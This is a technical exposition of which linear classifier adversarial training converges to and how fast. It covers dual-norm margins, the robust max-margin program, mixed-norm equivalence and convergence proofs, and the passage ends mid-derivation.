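# Which linear classifier adversarial training converges to, and how fast

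## Linear classifiers, margins and worst-case perturbations

A linear classifier sorts inputs into two classes by computing a weighted sum of each input's features and taking the sign of the result. Adversarial training is meant to make this or any other machine-learning model resistant to small deliberate changes in its inputs. Each training step moves every example to the position within a fixed distance that is worst for the classifier, then updates the weights on the moved examples. Practitioners mostly use the method on neural networks, which are hard to analyze exactly, but the linear case can be solved. If some linear classifier gets every training example right even after the perturbation, the weights grow for as long as training runs, and only their direction settles. That direction, and the number of steps needed to get near it, depend on the perturbations and the training algorithm.

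Linear classifiers can be very vulnerable to worst-case perturbations. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) trained a logistic regression model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it misclassified 1.6% of the images. When they shifted every pixel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the direction that most increased the model's loss, the error rate rose to 99%.

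### Separable data and a loss with no minimum

The training set has n examples, each a feature vector x_i with a label y_i equal to +1 or −1. A classifier with weight vector w predicts the sign of w·x. The score of an example is y_i w·x_i, which is positive exactly when the prediction is right. The data are linearly separable if some w gives every example a positive score. The score depends on x_i and y_i only through their product, so an example x with label −1 is interchangeable with −x labelled +1.

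Training minimizes the average of a loss ℓ(z) over the scores z. The two usual choices are the exponential loss, e^(−z), and the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−z)). Both are positive and fall towards zero as the score rises, and they are nearly equal for large scores.

If w separates the data, doubling w doubles every score and lowers every term of the loss. Scaling w up further drives the loss towards zero, but the loss never reaches zero, so it has no finite minimizer. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, show that it has no finite stationary point either. For any separating vector v, the inner product of v with the gradient of the loss is a sum of terms ℓ'(z_i) · y_i v·x_i. Each term is negative because ℓ'(z_i) is negative and y_i v·x_i is positive, so the gradient cannot be zero. Gradient descent with a small enough step still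 drives the gradient towards zero, which it can only do by sending the length of w to infinity.

Rescaling w by a positive number changes no prediction, so the growing length is harmless and only the direction w/‖w‖_2 matters. Typically a cone of directions separates the data, and the loss goes to zero along every one of them, so the loss alone does not determine the limit. A training algorithm's preference for one of these equally good solutions is its implicit bias. One can measure progress by the directional error, which is the Euclidean distance between the normalized weights and the limiting direction. Its square is 2(1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle between them. This relation matters when comparing papers, because some give rates for the distance and others for the cosine.

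### Distance to the boundary

The decision boundary is the set of points where w·x = 0. A training point's distance from it depends on the norm used to measure perturbations. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary length. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, so an ℓ∞ attack of radius ε may shift every feature by up to ε at once. In general, ℓ_q denotes the attack norm.

Every attack norm has a dual norm, which measures how much a perturbation can change a linear score:

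‖w‖_p = the maximum of w·δ over all δ with ‖δ‖_q ≤ 1, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The ℓ2 norm is its own dual. The dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

The distance formula follows in two steps. To carry x onto the boundary, a perturbation δ must cancel the score, so w·δ = −w·x. By the definition of the dual norm, |w·δ| is at most ‖w‖_p ‖δ‖_q, and some δ achieves equality. The smallest perturbation that reaches the boundary therefore has size

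ℓ_q distance from x to the boundary = |w·x| / ‖w‖_p.

A two-point dataset from *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice, 2026) shows that the choice of norm can change which classifier has the larger margin. The points are (1/2, 1/4) and (1/2, 1/2), both with label +1. With weights (2, 1), the first point has score 1.25. Dividing by the ℓ2 norm of the weights, √5, gives an ℓ2 distance to the decision boundary of 0.559, and dividing by their ℓ1 norm, 3, gives an ℓ∞ distance of 0.417. The second point is farther away in both norms, so these distances are the margins. With weights (1, 0), both points have score 1/2 and both norms of the weights are 1, so the margin is 1/2 in either norm, which is smaller than the ℓ2 margin of (2, 1) but larger than its ℓ∞ margin.

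| Weights | ℓ2 distance of the nearest point | ℓ∞ distance of the nearest point |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 0.559 | 0.417 |
| (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

So (2, 1) is safer against ℓ2 attacks, and (1, 0) is safer against ℓ∞ attacks. No linear classifier through the origin does better than (2, 1) in ℓ2 or (1, 0) in ℓ∞, because a point can't be farther from the boundary than from the origin, and the point (1/2, 1/4) is 0.559 from the origin in ℓ2 and 0.5 in ℓ∞.

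The ℓ_q margin of a classifier is the smallest ℓ_q distance from a training point to its boundary. Let γ_q be the largest margin that any classifier achieves on the data, and let u_q be the direction that achieves it, also known as the dual-norm max-margin classifier. In the example, γ_2 is 0.559 and γ_∞ is 0.5. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (Faghri, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) restates an older result from robust optimization that u_q is the linear classifier that withstands the largest ℓ_q perturbation of the training data and also, up to scale, the w of smallest dual norm that gives every example a score of at least 1. The second description is more convenient for computation. It holds because one can rescale w until its lowest score is exactly 1, and then the margin is 1/‖w‖_p.

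The gap between the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms of the weights widens with dimension. If all d weights have the same size m, the ℓ1 norm is md and the ℓ2 norm is m√d. For an image of 784 pixels, the ratio of the two is 28, so an ℓ∞ attack of radius ε does as much damage to this classifier as an ℓ2 attack of radius 28ε. Goodfellow and colleagues used essentially this argument to explain why changes too small to notice in any one pixel can add up to a large change in the output.

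### The worst perturbation in closed form

Adversarial training minimizes the robust loss, which is the average loss after each input has moved to its worst allowed position. Finding that position at the current weights is called the inner maximization. This is a hard search problem for a neural network but has a closed-form solution for a linear classifier.

Perturbing x by δ changes its score from y w·x to y w·x + y w·δ. With ‖δ‖_q ≤ ε, the extra term can fall as low as −ε‖w‖_p and no lower. Since the loss decreases in the score, the worst perturbation is the one that lowers the score most, and

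worst-case loss of an example = ℓ(y w·x − ε‖w‖_p).

For an ℓ2 attack, the perturbation that achieves this is δ = −εy w/‖w‖_2, a step of length ε straight toward the boundary. For an ℓ∞ attack, it is δ = −εy sign(w), which moves every coordinate by ε in the direction that lowers the score. Neither perturbation depends on x, so all examples with the same label move in the same way, and every score drops by the same amount. In the two-point dataset with weights (2, 1) and an ℓ∞ radius of 1/4, the drop is 0.75. The first point moves to (1/4, 0) and its score falls from 1.25 to 0.5, while the second point's score falls from 1.5 to 0.75.

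The robust logistic loss is then the average of

ln(1 + exp(−y_i w·x_i + ε‖w‖_p)),

the ordinary loss with one term added inside the exponent. (The version that Goodfellow and colleagues printed in 2014 multiplies that term by the label, which gives it the wrong sign for the negative class; Feng and Paudice have the correct form.) For the exponential loss the added term factors out altogether, and the robust loss is simply e^(ε‖w‖_p) times the clean one.

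This resembles regularization, the common practice of adding a multiple of a norm of the weights to the loss, except that here the norm is inside the loss. Once an example's attacked score is large, its loss is close to zero and the norm term has almost no effect, whereas a penalty outside the loss continues to apply however large the score is. Goodfellow and colleagues observed this difference in a neural network for handwritten digits. The network trained well on adversarial examples with ε = 0.25, but an ℓ1 penalty outside the loss on its first layer, with a coefficient of only 0.0025, left it stuck at over 5% training error.

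Li, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent Based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, showed that adversarial training is equivalent to clean training with an explicit ℓ_p penalty when the radius ε is above γ_q. No classifier then withstands all the perturbations, and a finite minimizer exists. If ε is below γ_q, the perturbed data remain separable, since weights a·u_q (with u_q scaled to dual norm 1) keep every attacked score at or above a(γ_q − ε). The robust loss again has infimum zero and no finite minimizer, so questions about a limiting direction arise only in this case.

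### Why training on the perturbed points works

The training algorithm computes the worst position of each example, treats those positions as fixed data, and takes an ordinary gradient step on them, rather than differentiating the closed form. The worst positions depend on w, but Danskin's theorem justifies ignoring this dependence when computing the step. In the version that *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) uses, the loss is convex in w for each fixed perturbation, and the subgradients of the worst-case loss (the slopes of the lines or planes that touch its graph from below) are exactly the averages of the gradients at the maximizing perturbations. *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (Charles, Wright and colleagues, 2019) concludes that, for linear classifiers, a gradient step at the perturbed points is a subgradient step on the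 robust loss, and a true gradient step wherever the worst perturbation is unique.

For ℓ2 attacks, the worst-case perturbation is unique except at w = 0. Training usually starts there, where no perturbation has any effect, so Li and colleagues take the first step on the clean data. For ℓ∞ attacks, a single zero weight is enough to break uniqueness. The worst-case perturbation may then move that coordinate by any amount up to ε, and the robust loss has a kink.

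A subgradient step at a kink in the loss need not reduce the loss. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), the paper behind much of modern adversarial training, contains a corollary implying that a small enough step always does. Latorre, Krawczuk and Dadi refuted it with a counterexample in *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* (2023). The same failure occurs in the linear setting. Take one example at (0.4, 0.1) with label +1, weights (1, 0) and an ℓ∞ radius of 0.25. The attacked score is 0.15. One of the worst positions is (0.15, 0.35), and a step of size s in that direction gives weights (1 + 0.15s, 0.35s). The new attacked score is 0.15 − 0.03s, so the loss increases for every s > 0. If the attack instead leaves the second coordinate unchanged, the step raises the score to 0.15 + 0.0075s. Feng and Paudice make that second choice by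 setting the slope of |w_j| to zero at w_j = 0, and note that PyTorch does the same. This convention helps here but does not guarantee descent in general.

### The baseline: gradient descent on clean data

With ε = 0, adversarial training reduces to ordinary training, whose limit has been known since 2017. Soudry and colleagues proved that gradient descent with a sufficiently small constant step size on separable data converges in direction to u_2, the ℓ2 max-margin classifier, from any starting point. (The theorem also covers a classifier with a constant offset, entered as an extra feature equal to 1, but the offset then counts towards the norm, so the limit differs slightly from the textbook support vector machine.) Gradient descent converges to u_2 because the loss has an exponential tail. An example whose score is higher by k contributes less to the gradient by a factor of about e^k,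 so the examples with the lowest scores dominate the gradient as the weights grow. Eventually the updates combine only the nearest points, and the max-margin direction is the only separating direction that such updates can maintain.

Their theorem also shows that w(t) equals ŵ ln t plus a remainder, where ŵ points along u_2 and has length 1/γ_2. For almost every dataset the remainder stays bounded, so the directional error shrinks like 1/ln t. For degenerate datasets they guarantee only a rate of ln ln t / ln t. Ji and Telgarsky (2018), in *Risk and parameter convergence of logistic regression*, independently reached the same limit and extended the analysis to data that isn't linearly separable. Their bound of ln ln t / ln t is on the squared error, so it is weaker than the same bound on the error itself.

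The direction converges slowly because the gradient shrinks as the weights grow. Let r be the length of w along u_2. The loss is roughly e^(−γ_2 r), and the gradient is of the same order, so each step adds to r an amount that is exponentially small in r. Solving this gives r ≈ (ln t)/γ_2. Any sideways displacement the weights picked up early on stays about the same, so the directional error shrinks only as r grows, roughly like 1/ln t. Halving the error therefore requires squaring the number of steps. An error of 0.1 after a thousand steps becomes 0.05 after a million and 0.025 after a trillion. The training loss falls much faster, like 1/t, so it is tiny while the direction is still visibly off.

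With constant step sizes, the logarithmic rate cannot be improved in general. For the exponential loss, Ji and Telgarsky (2019), in *Characterizing the implicit bias via a primal-dual analysis*, proved an error bound of order ln n / ln t for typical data and showed that some datasets attain it. Their example has one point close to the boundary and n − 1 copies of another point farther out and off to one side. The copies dominate the early gradients and push the weights sideways by at least ln(n/2), and the close point, which alone determines u_2, does not pull them back. Step sizes that grow in inverse proportion to the loss reduce the error to order ln n / t.

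Clean training converges to the best classifier for ℓ2 attacks, whatever attack the classifier will later face. On the two-point dataset, it converges to the direction of (2, 1). An ℓ∞ perturbation of size 0.45 is enough to make that classifier fail on the first point, while (1, 0) still gets both points right. Adversarial training can do better because it converges to a different direction, the robust max-margin direction. Among weight vectors of unit ℓ2 length, this one has the largest score margin left after the attack.

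## Computing the classifier that training approaches

Under an ℓ_q attack of radius ε, every score drops by ε‖w‖_p. The robust max-margin direction u_{2,q}(ε) is therefore the w that maximizes

min_i y_i w·x_i − ε‖w‖_p, subject to ‖w‖_2 = 1,

and the maximum is γ_{2,q}(ε). Li and colleagues turn this into a variant of the support vector machine, the classical method for finding a max-margin classifier:

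minimize ½‖w‖_2² subject to y_i w·x_i ≥ ε‖w‖_p + 1 for every i.

The constraint requires each example to keep a score of at least 1 after the worst perturbation. At ε = 0 the program is the ordinary support vector machine without an offset. *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training* (Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi, 2020) likewise states that gradient descent with small enough steps approaches the direction of this program's solution.

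The two problems have the same solution up to scale. If a unit vector has margin m > 0 after the attack, dividing it by m gives a vector of length 1/m whose scores under attack are at least 1. Maximizing the margin is therefore equivalent to minimizing the length. If ŵ solves the program, then u_{2,q}(ε) = ŵ/‖ŵ‖_2 and γ_{2,q}(ε) = 1/‖ŵ‖_2.

The program is convex and has only one solution, so standard software can find it. For an ℓ∞ attack, where p = 1, replacing each |w_j| in the constraints with a new variable a_j, and requiring a_j ≥ w_j and a_j ≥ −w_j, gives a quadratic program with linear constraints.

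A solution exists exactly when ε < γ_q. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi express this condition as a bound on ‖w‖_p, calling the data robustly separable if some w with ‖w‖_p ≤ 1/ε gives every example a score above 1. It therefore makes sense to compute γ_q first, by minimizing ‖w‖_p over all w that give every example a score of at least 1 and taking the reciprocal of the minimum. For ℓ∞ attacks, this minimization is a linear program.

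### Balls around the data, and a mixed norm

The same program also gives the ordinary ℓ2 max-margin classifier of a larger dataset, in which a solid ℓ_q ball of radius ε replaces each training point and keeps its label. (For an ℓ∞ attack, the balls are squares or cubes.) This dataset has infinitely many points, but one constraint per ball is enough because the lowest score on a ball is y_i w·x_i − ε‖w‖_p.

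Multiplying every example by its label makes all labels +1. The ℓ2 max-margin direction then points from the origin to the nearest point of the convex hull of the data. With an attack, it points to the nearest point of the convex hull of the perturbation balls around the examples, and the distance from the origin to that point is γ_{2,q}(ε).

Li and colleagues also move the attack out of the constraints and into the objective:

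minimize ‖w‖_2 + λ‖w‖_p subject to y_i w·x_i ≥ 1 for every i.

The candidates are now ordinary separators of the clean data. Li and colleagues infer from the optimality conditions that a suitable λ exists, and a short argument gives its value. Write γ for γ_{2,q}(ε). By definition, no w has a lowest attacked score above γ‖w‖_2. If all its clean scores are at least 1, then 1 − ε‖w‖_p ≤ γ‖w‖_2, which rearranges to

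‖w‖_2 + (ε/γ)‖w‖_p ≥ 1/γ.

Equality holds only if w points along u_{2,q}(ε) and its lowest score is 1. So the robust max-margin classifier is the minimizer when λ = ε/γ_{2,q}(ε). As ε rises from 0 to γ_q, the margin γ_{2,q}(ε) falls continuously to 0, and λ rises from 0 to infinity.

The sum ‖w‖_2 + λ‖w‖_p is itself a norm, hence the name "mixed-norm margin". The minimizer withstands any ℓ_q attack of radius ε, followed by the largest possible further movement in ℓ2. The ℓ_q part comes from the attack, and the ℓ2 part arises because gradient descent is biased toward weight vectors with small ℓ2 norm, whatever data it trains on.

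### The two-point dataset, step by step

Take again the points (1/2, 1/4) and (1/2, 1/2), both labelled +1, with an ℓ∞ attack of radius ε < 1/2. The program is to minimize ½(w_1² + w_2²) subject to

w_1/2 + w_2/4 − ε(|w_1| + |w_2|) ≥ 1,
w_1/2 + w_2/2 − ε(|w_1| + |w_2|) ≥ 1.

Neither weight can be negative at the solution, since setting a negative weight to zero would raise both left-hand sides and shorten w. With w_2 ≥ 0, the second constraint follows from the first. That leaves

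(1/2 − ε)w_1 + (1/4 − ε)w_2 ≥ 1, with w_1, w_2 ≥ 0.

If ε < 1/4, both coefficients are positive. The shortest w that satisfies the constraint is then perpendicular to the constraint's boundary line, so it is proportional to (1/2 − ε, 1/4 − ε). If ε ≥ 1/4, a nonzero w_2 adds length without helping to satisfy the constraint, so w_2 = 0 and the direction remains (1, 0) until ε reaches γ_∞ = 1/2.

Geometrically, a square of half-width ε surrounds each point. When ε < 1/4, the point in the squares nearest the origin is the lower left corner of the first square, at (1/2 − ε, 1/4 − ε). That corner reaches the horizontal axis at ε = 1/4. For larger ε, the nearest point is (1/2 − ε, 0), on the left side of the same square.

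The first point is closer to the decision boundary in every case, so each ℓ∞ margin is that point's score divided by the ℓ1 norm of the weights. At ε = 0.1, the weights are (0.4, 0.15), so the first point's score is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.25 = 0.2375 and the ℓ1 norm is 0.55.

| ε | Weights, up to scale | ℓ∞ margin | ℓ2 margin | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.5, 0.25) | 0.3125/0.75 = 0.417 | 0.559 | 0 |
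| 0.1 | (0.4, 0.15) | 0.2375/0.55 = 0.432 | 0.556 | 0.234 |
| 0.2 | (0.3, 0.05) | 0.1625/0.35 = 0.464 | 0.534 | 0.658 |
| 0.25 | (0.25, 0) | 0.125/0.25 = 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

We can use the mixed-norm form to check the second row. Scaled so that its lowest score is 1, the classifier (0.4, 0.15) becomes (1.684, 0.632), and ‖w‖_2 + 0.234‖w‖_1 is 2.341. On the same scale, the sum is higher for both the ℓ2 max-margin classifier, (1.6, 0.8), at 2.351, and the ℓ∞ max-margin classifier, (2, 0), at 2.468.

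The radius used in training poorly predicts the radius the classifier withstands. Li and colleagues point out that the limit has an ℓ_q margin of at least ε, but training at ε = 0.1 here produces a margin of 0.432, and clean training already gives 0.417. Most of the improvement comes between ε = 0.1 and 0.25, and raising ε further does not increase the margin.

For a dataset with a single example x labelled +1, Feng and Paudice show that the j-th weight is proportional to sign(x_j) · max(|x_j| − ε, 0). The attack removes every feature smaller than ε in magnitude and shrinks the others by ε. The two-point dataset follows this formula because the second point never affects the solution. With more examples, the nearest point of the hull can be a mixture of several perturbed examples, and one generally has to solve the program numerically.

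### When the limit is the dual-norm classifier

Let u_q be the classifier that withstands the largest ℓ_q attack. Training against ℓ2 attacks converges to u_2 at every radius ε below γ_2. The attack reduces the margin of every unit vector by the same amount ε, so it doesn't change their ranking, and u_{2,2}(ε) = u_2 with margin γ_2 − ε. Training on clean data also converges to u_2, so an ℓ2 attack in this range can change only how fast training converges.

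For other attacks, it is not always true. Li and colleagues give a counterexample with the points (10, 1), labelled +1, and (−10, −1), labelled −1, for which u_2 is proportional to (10, 1) and u_∞ is (1, 0). Gradient descent against an ℓ∞ attack of radius 0.5 converges to the direction of (19, 1), which lies between u_2 and u_∞. Its ℓ∞ margin is 191/20 = 9.55, compared with 9.18 for u_2 and 10 for u_∞.

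Increasing the radius ε increases λ, which puts more weight on ‖w‖_p and moves the limit towards u_q. When the lowest score is fixed at 1, the ℓ_q and ℓ2 margins are 1/‖w‖_p and 1/‖w‖_2, so as ε grows, the ℓ_q margin never falls and the ℓ2 margin never rises. The limit's ℓ_q margin is greater than ε and at most γ_q, so it approaches γ_q as ε does. If u_q is unique, the limit's direction then converges to u_q.

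For ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks, the limit reaches u_q before the radius reaches γ_q, as at ε = 1/4 in the two-point dataset. The unit balls of the dual norms have flat faces and sharp corners, so moving a distance s away from the separators of smallest dual norm raises ‖w‖_p by at least ks, where k > 0 depends on the data, and lowers ‖w‖_2 by at most s. When λ > 1/k, the increase in λ‖w‖_p exceeds any decrease in ‖w‖_2. For attack norms between ℓ1 and ℓ∞, the dual unit balls have no such corners, and the limit may reach u_q only as ε → γ_q.

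The classifiers can also coincide at every radius. This happens when one separator has both the smallest ℓ2 norm and the smallest dual norm, because it then minimizes the mixed norm for every λ. The four-point dataset that Li and colleagues used for their ℓ∞ experiment is an example. After multiplication by the labels, its points are (−0.5, 1), (0.5, 1), (0.75, 1) and (2, 1), and u_2, u_∞ and u_{2,∞}(0.5) are all (0, 1). The experiment could therefore show that training converges to (0, 1), but it could not distinguish among the three classifiers.

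Adversarial training with gradient descent therefore converges to a classifier that balances the ℓ2 and ℓ_q margins, and the attack radius determines the balance. Training reaches u_q at every allowed radius only if the dataset is favourable or the optimizer matches the attack norm, as coordinate descent does for ℓ∞ attacks.

### Ties for the largest ℓ_q margin

Faghri and colleagues note that the classifier u_q need not be unique. Classifiers can tie for the largest margin only under ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks, because the other dual norms are strictly convex. For example, with the single point (1, 1) and an ℓ∞ attack, all non-negative weights that sum to 1 have the largest possible margin, 1.

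The robust program still has a unique solution, because its ℓ2 term breaks the tie. As ε → γ_q, the limit approaches the tied classifier with the largest ℓ2 margin. Suppose every classifier is scaled so that its lowest score is 1, and w* has the smallest ℓ2 norm among those with the smallest dual norm. The minimizer of the mixed norm has a dual norm at least as large as that of w*, so its ℓ2 norm can be no larger than that of w*. As λ → ∞, this bound still holds and the minimizer's dual norm approaches the minimum. Only w* has the minimum dual norm and satisfies the ℓ2 bound, so the minimizer approaches w*. For the point (1, 1), the limit is equal weights at every radius below 1.

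Near-ties matter more in practice. If the point is (1, 0.99) instead, u_∞ is unique and equal to (1, 0). At ε = 0.9, the limit is still proportional to (0.1, 0.09), about 42 degrees away from u_∞, but the limit's ℓ∞ margin is 0.995, almost the maximum of 1. A large angle from u_q is therefore weak evidence that a classifier lacks ℓ_q robustness, so it's safer to compare margins directly.

### Radii that no classifier withstands

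At ε = γ_q exactly, adversarial training need not find u_q. Faghri and colleagues explain that the average loss can be lower for a classifier that gets one example wrong but is very confident about the rest. Take ten copies of (1, 3) and one of (1, −3), all labelled +1, with an ℓ∞ attack of radius γ_∞ = 1. Under attack, u_∞ = (1, 0) gives every example a score of 0, so its exponential loss is 1 however it is scaled. Setting the second weight to 0.27 lowers the loss to 0.80 for any non-negative first weight. The ten copies then have positive attacked scores, while (1, −3) has an attacked score of −1.08 and is misclassified.

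Above γ_q, the weights no longer have a reason to grow without bound. Every w has at least one example whose score is at most γ_q‖w‖_p, so the attacked score of that example is at most −(ε − γ_q)‖w‖_p. With the exponential loss, the average over n examples is at least

(1/n) · exp((ε − γ_q)‖w‖_p),

which grows in every direction. The robust loss is convex, so it has a finite minimizer.

Li and colleagues also state in Proposition 3.1 that this minimizer is unique, but they prove only that one exists. With ℓ∞ attacks, there can be several. Suppose the data are (1, 1) and (0.2, 0.2), both labelled +1, so that γ_∞ = 0.2, and let ε = 0.3. The two features are duplicates, and for non-negative weights the robust loss depends only on the sum of the weights. Any non-negative weights that sum to ln(7)/0.8 ≈ 2.43 minimize it. These minimizers make the same predictions on inputs whose two features are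 equal, but can differ on other inputs.

If the radius ε is large enough, the minimizer is w = 0, which gives every input a score of 0. Let x̄ be the average of y_i x_i. The average attacked score is w·x̄ − ε‖w‖_p, which is never positive if ‖x̄‖_q ≤ ε. Because the loss is convex and decreasing, the average loss is then never below its value at w = 0. In the two-point dataset, x̄ is (1/2, 3/8), whose largest coordinate is 1/2, the same as the margin γ_∞. As ε passes 1/2, the result of training on this dataset therefore changes directly from the most robust classifier to w = 0. Other datasets have a range of radii between the margin and ‖x̄‖_q where the minimizer is finite and nonzero. Faghri and colleagues describe the corresponding endpoint for models that can output a constant, which always predict the more frequent label at a very large radius.

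A radius can also become too large as the dataset grows, because adding examples never raises γ_q. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi calculate when this happens for two Gaussian classes with opposite means, as the number of examples n and the number of features d grow in proportion. The probability that the data are robustly separable approaches 1 below a critical ratio n/d and 0 above it. If the noise has unit variance in every direction and each mean is at ℓ2 distance 1 from the origin, their formula puts the critical ratio at about 3.7 examples per feature without an attack and about 1.5 under an ℓ2 attack of radius 0.5. In this setting, if the radius stays fixed as more data are collected, there will eventually be no limiting direction.

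### Regularization, and an older equivalence

Above γ_q, adversarial training is equivalent to clean training with an ℓ_p penalty, and for the exponential loss one can work out the penalty coefficient. The robust loss is e^(ε‖w‖_p) L(w), where L is the clean loss. At a minimizer ŵ, setting the slope to zero and cancelling the exponential factor gives

∇L(ŵ) + ε L(ŵ) s = 0,

where s is a subgradient of ‖w‖_p at ŵ. This is exactly the condition for ŵ to minimize L(w) + λ‖w‖_p with λ = ε L(ŵ). (The proof by Li and colleagues uses the robust loss in place of L(ŵ), which makes λ too large by a factor of e^(ε‖ŵ‖_p). Their conclusion that some λ works is unaffected.) In the duplicate-feature example, L(ŵ) is 0.351 and λ is 0.105.

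This equivalence is fairly weak because the two objectives are different functions that share a minimizer, and computing λ requires knowing that minimizer. The derivation relies on the exponential factor cancelling. It doesn't apply to the logistic loss, because there the attack also changes the relative influence of the examples.

A stronger equivalence is older. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, study the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − score), which is zero once a score reaches 1. Their adversary has one budget for the whole training set: the sizes of all the perturbations, measured in ℓ_q, may add up to at most c. If the data are not separable, the worst-case total hinge loss equals

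the clean total hinge loss + c‖w‖_p

for every w, and not only at the minimizer. A support vector machine with a norm penalty is thus already a robust classifier, and the penalty coefficient is the adversary's budget.

The proof depends on the data not being separable, so that every classifier gets some example wrong. The hinge loss of that example rises by one for each unit its score falls, so an adversary that uses the whole budget on it raises the loss by c‖w‖_p. Splitting the budget across examples can't raise the loss further, because the hinge loss never rises by more than one per unit. On separable data, a classifier may give every example a score well above 1, and a small perturbation then doesn't change the loss. In that case, the penalized loss is only an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

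Adversarial training gives each example its own budget of ε, so the perturbations across n examples can add up to nε. Xu and colleagues consider such models overly conservative because they let the adversary disturb every example at once. The penalized problem in the older work also differs in always having a finite minimizer, whereas the robust loss has one only when ε is large enough, as Li, Fang and colleagues (2019) remark in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, an earlier version of their paper. When ε is below γ_q, no penalty coefficient reproduces adversarial training, because adversarial training then converges only in direction and not to a finite solution.

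## Why gradient descent reaches this direction

The robust program defines u_{2,q}(ε) without reference to any training algorithm, so showing that gradient descent converges to this direction requires a separate proof. Li and colleagues prove this for the exponential loss, first for ℓ2 attacks and then for other attack norms. As before, we multiply every example by its label so that all labels are +1, and scale the data so that no example is longer than 1. The robust loss R(w) is the average of exp(−w·x_i + ε‖w‖_p). Training starts at w = 0, takes one step of size 1 on the clean data, and then takes steps of constant size η on the attacked data.

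### ℓ2 attacks

For ℓ2 attacks with ε below γ_2, the limit is u_2, and every update has a positive component along it. The attack moves x_i to x_i − εw/‖w‖_2, and the negative gradient is the average of these attacked examples, each multiplied by its loss. Under u_2, the clean example has a score of at least γ_2, and moving it a distance ε lowers that score by at most ε. Every attacked example therefore has a component of at least γ_2 − ε along u_2, so

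−∇R(w)·u_2 ≥ (γ_2 − ε) R(w).

This holds at any w, however poor the current classifier is.

The inequality also implies that the weights stay away from the origin, where ‖w‖_2 has a kink and R is not differentiable. The usual descent argument needs bounded curvature, but the curvature of ‖w‖_2 is 1/‖w‖_2, which grows without bound near the origin. The first step moves the weights to the average of the clean examples, whose component along u_2 is at least γ_2. Later steps only increase that component, so ‖w‖_2 stays at or above γ_2.

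With the origin out of reach, the curvature of R at w is at most

[(1 + ε)² + 2ε/γ_2] R(w).

The curvature falls with the loss, so a step size that is safe after the first step remains safe. Li and colleagues allow any η up to

(γ_2/e) / ((1 + ε)³γ_2 + 2ε(1 + ε)),

which is about 0.12 for the two-point dataset with an ℓ2 radius of 0.25. (One inequality in their derivation of this limit points the wrong way. The proof strictly covers steps up to (1 + ε)e^(−ε) times the stated limit, a reduction of at most 26%.) Each step then lowers R by at least (η/2)‖∇R‖_2².

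To get a rate from this, compare the weights with a fixed vector v. Because R is convex, each step reduces the squared distance to v by at least 2η times the amount by which the new loss exceeds R(v). Adding up the steps gives

R(w_t) ≤ R(v) + ‖w_1 − v‖_2² / (2η(t − 1)).

A longer v along u_2 has a lower loss but lies farther from the starting point. Li and colleagues choose v = u_2 · ln t/(γ_2 − ε), which gives every example an attacked score of at least ln t. Then R(v) is at most 1/t, and

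R(w_t) = O(ln² t / (ηt(γ_2 − ε)²)).

A falling loss forces the weights to grow. Any w leaves some example with an attacked score of at most (γ_2 − ε)‖w‖_2, so R(w) is at least exp(−(γ_2 − ε)‖w‖_2)/n. Rearranged, this is

‖w‖_2 ≥ ln(1/(nR(w))) / (γ_2 − ε),

and the norm grows at least as fast as ln t/(γ_2 − ε), to leading order. (Li and colleagues take a longer route through the support vectors and get a slightly weaker bound.)

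It remains to show that w_⊥, the part of the weights w perpendicular to u_2, doesn't also grow. The support vectors are the examples closest to the decision boundary of u_2. Let α be the largest number such that, for every unit vector perpendicular to u_2, some support vector has a component of at least α along that vector. Li and colleagues assume that the support vectors span the whole space and that α is positive.

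If w_⊥ is long, some support vector points at least partly the opposite way. w_⊥ lowers that example's score by at least α‖w_⊥‖_2, which raises its loss by a factor of at least e^(α‖w_⊥‖_2), and the example pulls w_⊥ back. Examples on the same side as w_⊥ push it further out, but w_⊥ raises their scores, which shrinks their losses. If it raises an example's score by a, the outward push is proportional to a·e^(−a), which is never more than 1/e. The inward pull is stronger once ‖w_⊥‖_2 reaches (1 + ln n)/α. The attack also shrinks w_⊥, along with the rest of w, because it subtracts a multiple of w from every example.

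A finite step can still overshoot, but the squared lengths of all steps after the first add up to at most 2R(w_1), so overshooting adds only a constant. Li and colleagues conclude that ‖w_⊥‖_2 never exceeds K = (1 + ln n)/α + 20.

The sine of the angle θ between w and u_2 is ‖w_⊥‖_2/‖w‖_2. At a fixed radius, the directional error is therefore of order K(γ_2 − ε)/ln t, which has the same dependence on t as in clean training. The factor γ_2 − ε makes a speed-up possible when the radius depends on the number of steps. Li and colleagues give a looser bound on 1 − cos θ, K²/‖w‖_2² + K/‖w‖_2, where the second term allows for the inner product of w_⊥ and u_2. That inner product is zero, so the first term is enough.

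### Other attack norms

For an ℓ_q attack, u_{2,q}(ε) takes the place of u_2. Every attacked example lies in the ball around its clean position, and every point of these balls has a score of at least γ_{2,q}(ε) under u_{2,q}(ε). Hence

−∇R(w)·u_{2,q}(ε) ≥ γ_{2,q}(ε) R(w),

and the same steps give a robust loss of O(ln² t/(ηt γ_{2,q}(ε)²)), provided the curvature bound holds. The argument about w_⊥ doesn't carry over, because the attack no longer moves examples parallel to w and may push w_⊥ outwards.

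Li and colleagues first give an informal reason why no other limit is possible. After many steps, w is a sum of attacked examples x_i − εs with non-negative coefficients, where s is the gradient of ‖w‖_p and depends only on the direction of w. If that direction settles, so does s. Examples whose attacked scores grow faster than the lowest one contribute a vanishing share. Scaled so that its lowest attacked score is 1, a limit must then satisfy

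w = Σ a_i (x_i − εs), with a_i ≥ 0,
w·x_i − ε‖w‖_p ≥ 1 for every i,
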